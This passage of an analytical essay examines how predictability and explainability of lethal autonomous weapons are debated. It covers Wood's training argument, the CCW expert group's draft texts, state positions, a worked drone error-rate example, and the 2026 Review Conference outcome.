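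For opaque systems, he distinguishes unsupervised weapons from those with a human overseer. Explanations are no use during an unsupervised attack, because nobody is there to read them. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the weapon's decisions. A full list would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit a factor that turned out to matter.

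Explanations can reach an overseer in time, but Wood thinks they may do more harm than good. A short explanation can mislead. In an example he takes from Cynthia Rudin, an image program highlighted the parts of a picture of a dog that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, then highlighted almost the same parts as evidence for a flute. A fuller explanation takes time that soldiers in combat don't have. An army that trusts explanations may also conclude that anyone with general training can supervise any system, and so neglect the training that would have prevented mistakes.

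Wood would rather have soldiers train for a long time with the particular system they will use. He compares this to working with animals in combat. A handler can learn to predict what a dog will do without a theory of how the dog's brain works.

Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision on weapon reviews, argues the opposite in a podcast. It says that we will lose predictability if we don't understand a system well enough, so understanding is crucial to human control.

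Much of this disagreement depends on whether the weapon is in familiar conditions. A soldier who has trained with a targeting system in the forest may predict its behavior there very well without any explanation of how it works. In the desert her experience is of little help, and it would be useful for her to know that the system had been relying on the green background. But an engineer can discover this before deployment and simply tell her not to use the system in the desert. Someone then needs the explanation, though not necessarily the soldier, which is close to what Wood says.

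Wood's confidence in training is easier to question. UNIDIR warned that teams of humans and machines would not be enough to prevent accidents. Research in aerospace had found that more automation can make an operator's job harder, because the operator may struggle to work out what the machine is doing just when there is little time to step in. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because a handler can rely on what people know about dogs in general, while a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight. Wood also sets aside systems that keep learning in the field and assumes that armies are trying to obey the law, so his argument does not cover some of the most worrying cases.

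### From "anticipated" to "predictable"

Since 2024, a group of governmental experts has been trying to agree on elements of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, within the framework of the CCW. The chair of the group collects possible wording in a "rolling text". The version in *GGE on LAWS's Rolling text (2025)*, from December of that year, does not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable". It covers much of the same ground in other terms:

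- **Effects:** states may not use such a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires in the circumstances.
- **People:** those responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. To make this possible, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
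- **Learning:** the weapon should not be able to change the parameters of its mission significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- **Understanding:** states should test weapons, partly in realistic simulations, and train the people in charge, so that people understand what the weapons can do and what effects to expect.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text from 5 June 2026 and a draft final report from 7 July. The language had become more explicit by the July draft. According to *ICRC's Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2026)*, paragraph 39(c) of that draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Paragraph 32 kept the ban on using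 weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

The ICRC, which works to protect victims of war, often describes its aim as a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but in its August 2026 paper it proposes no new clause containing that word. It defends paragraph 32 as essential and says that, together with 39(c), the paragraph puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The new prohibition it proposes is on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It also wants states to use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

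The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September and argued about how predictable a weapon must be. An automatic transcript of one meeting, in *United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies (2026)*, shows that Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently" or "adequately" before "predictable", as France had proposed. The chair's latest suggestion had apparently left the qualifier out. Singapore said that other delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the text required.

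The states gave different reasons for their positions:

| State | What it wanted | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | "adequately" or a similar qualifier | A weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, but the terms have separate technical meanings |
| United Kingdom | "sufficiently predictable"; "explainable" in place of "traceable" | None of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, and tracing how an AI system reached an output is part of explaining it |
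| Mexico | keep the terms | They support meaningful human control and accountability |
| Ukraine | keep "predictable" and "reliable" | Anyone who uses such a weapon responsibly must want it to be both |
| Spain | keep the terms | They are cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law |

Peru and Panama also wanted to keep the requirements. No state that spoke in that meeting asked the chair to delete "predictable" altogether, although some delegations had apparently argued elsewhere that such concepts match no existing legal duty.

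In reply to this last argument, a speaker for Utrecht University conceded that no treaty on the law of war makes predictability a separate requirement, but said that other duties assume it. An attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage, and nobody can weigh that harm without being able to foresee the attack's effects. The speaker suggested addressing the substance throughout the text instead of relying on disputed labels. States could, for example, keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what a weapon did.

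The suggestion is sensible because the labels hide real differences. The December text is about anticipating the *effects* of an attack, whereas paragraph 39(c) also covered the weapon's *functions*. A weapon's functions can be perfectly predictable even when its effects are not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that recognises this bus every time is working as designed, but whether it kills soldiers or civilians depends on when it strikes.

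### Predictable to whom, about what, and where

These definitions and proposals differ in how many of the blanks in a claim about predictability they fill:

| Source | Who should be able to predict | What they should foresee | Within what limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holland Michel, on operational predictability | The people who deploy the system | Its exact actions | A single mission |
| Wallach | Not stated | Its behaviour and the intended result | The task people designed it for |
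| Wood | The soldier who uses it | Its response to given inputs | The places where the soldier plans to use it |
| December 2025 rolling text | Those responsible for its use | The effects of an attack | The circumstances of use, with limits on time, area, targets and number of engagements |
| Australia's proposal | The people whose judgement governs its use | Its functioning and effects | Not stated |

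Requiring a weapon's exact actions to be predictable is too strict, since even a harmless mapping drone would fail that test. The December text is the most specific, and its limits on time and place matter more than they might seem to.

Suppose a drone searches for military trucks and, in a certain region, mistakes a civilian vehicle for one about once in every 1,000 hours of watching a square kilometre. If it watches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will make a mistake about once in 6,000 missions. If it watches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it will make one mistake per mission on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The drone and its program are the same on both missions, but only the short one lets the commander confidently predict that no civilian vehicle will be hit by mistake.

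The limits also reduce the risk that the scene will change. A commander who has just looked at a road has a fair idea of who will be on it ten minutes later, but not ten hours later. A weapon's predictability therefore depends partly on where and for how long a commander uses it, so the phrase "unpredictable weapon" is misleading if it suggests a fixed property of the machine. Some weapons may be so erratic that no practical limits would help, and banning the weapon itself makes most sense for those.

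The text does not specify how much confidence is enough. "Adequately" and "sufficiently" imply that predictability comes in degrees, but they don't establish whether one mistake in 6,000 missions is acceptable, or one in 100. According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, Holland Michel's 2020 recommendations included a common vocabulary and standard measures for grading predictability. Six years later, diplomats were still debating whether to include such an adverb.

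### Whether existing law is enough

Some states think they need no new treaty. They would rather deal with autonomous weapons through their own procedures for developing and reviewing weapons, as they do with other military technology. Their case can be put as follows:

1. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, whatever the technology.
2. It already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and requires attackers to take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.
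3. An attacker who can't foresee or limit a weapon's effects can't meet those requirements.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore already illegal, and a new ban would add nothing.

The argument is convincing about paragraph 32, which prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". Existing law therefore determines what the paragraph prohibits. The ICRC also describes the paragraph as a way of putting existing prohibitions into practice, and complains that the draft as a whole needs to do more than restate the law.

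But a general rule can be correct and still give little guidance. *UNIDIR's Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, said that nobody had made sufficiently clear what role predictability and understandability play in complying with existing law, or how to measure and enforce suitable thresholds. Two armies could accept all four steps and still disagree about whether a drone may search for ten hours. A treaty that fixed limits on area and duration, or required specific tests, would settle questions that the existing law leaves to each state.

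National weapons reviews are also uneven. Ukraine pointed out in September that some states have joined the Additional Protocol but have no effective procedure for reviewing weapons, while others have good procedures without having joined. UNIDIR noted that autonomous weapons may cause accidents outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply.

The ICRC wants to go beyond existing law mainly because it considers some uses too risky to leave to case-by-case judgement. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would be easier to apply than paragraph 32, because nobody would have to measure how predictable a weapon is. But it would also prohibit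 a weapon that could make such distinctions well, if someone built one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for a week, ending on 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead gave states two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing them to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

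Anews reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged, however, that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thorneycroft, welcomed the move to drafting an instrument after more than ten years of discussion.

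Supporters of a treaty argue against delay because armies are developing these weapons faster than diplomats can agree on rules for them. Campaigners say that armed drones capable of striking targets independently are already in use in a few conflicts. They called the result of the talks "watered-down" and blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. The Associated Press attributes both countries' resistance to their wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. Under the rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any one country can block a decision, so states that want few restrictions do not need to persuade the others.

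The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It contrasted them with a bullet, which follows a predictable path once fired. The comparison illustrates the worry well but doesn't mark a clear boundary, since some autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar stations, are also fairly predictable. A binding rule would still have to specify which effects a commander must foresee, and for how long after launch.

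The ICRC also reminded states that in October 163 of them had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. That majority cannot impose a protocol under the CCW, because every member keeps a veto under the new mandate.
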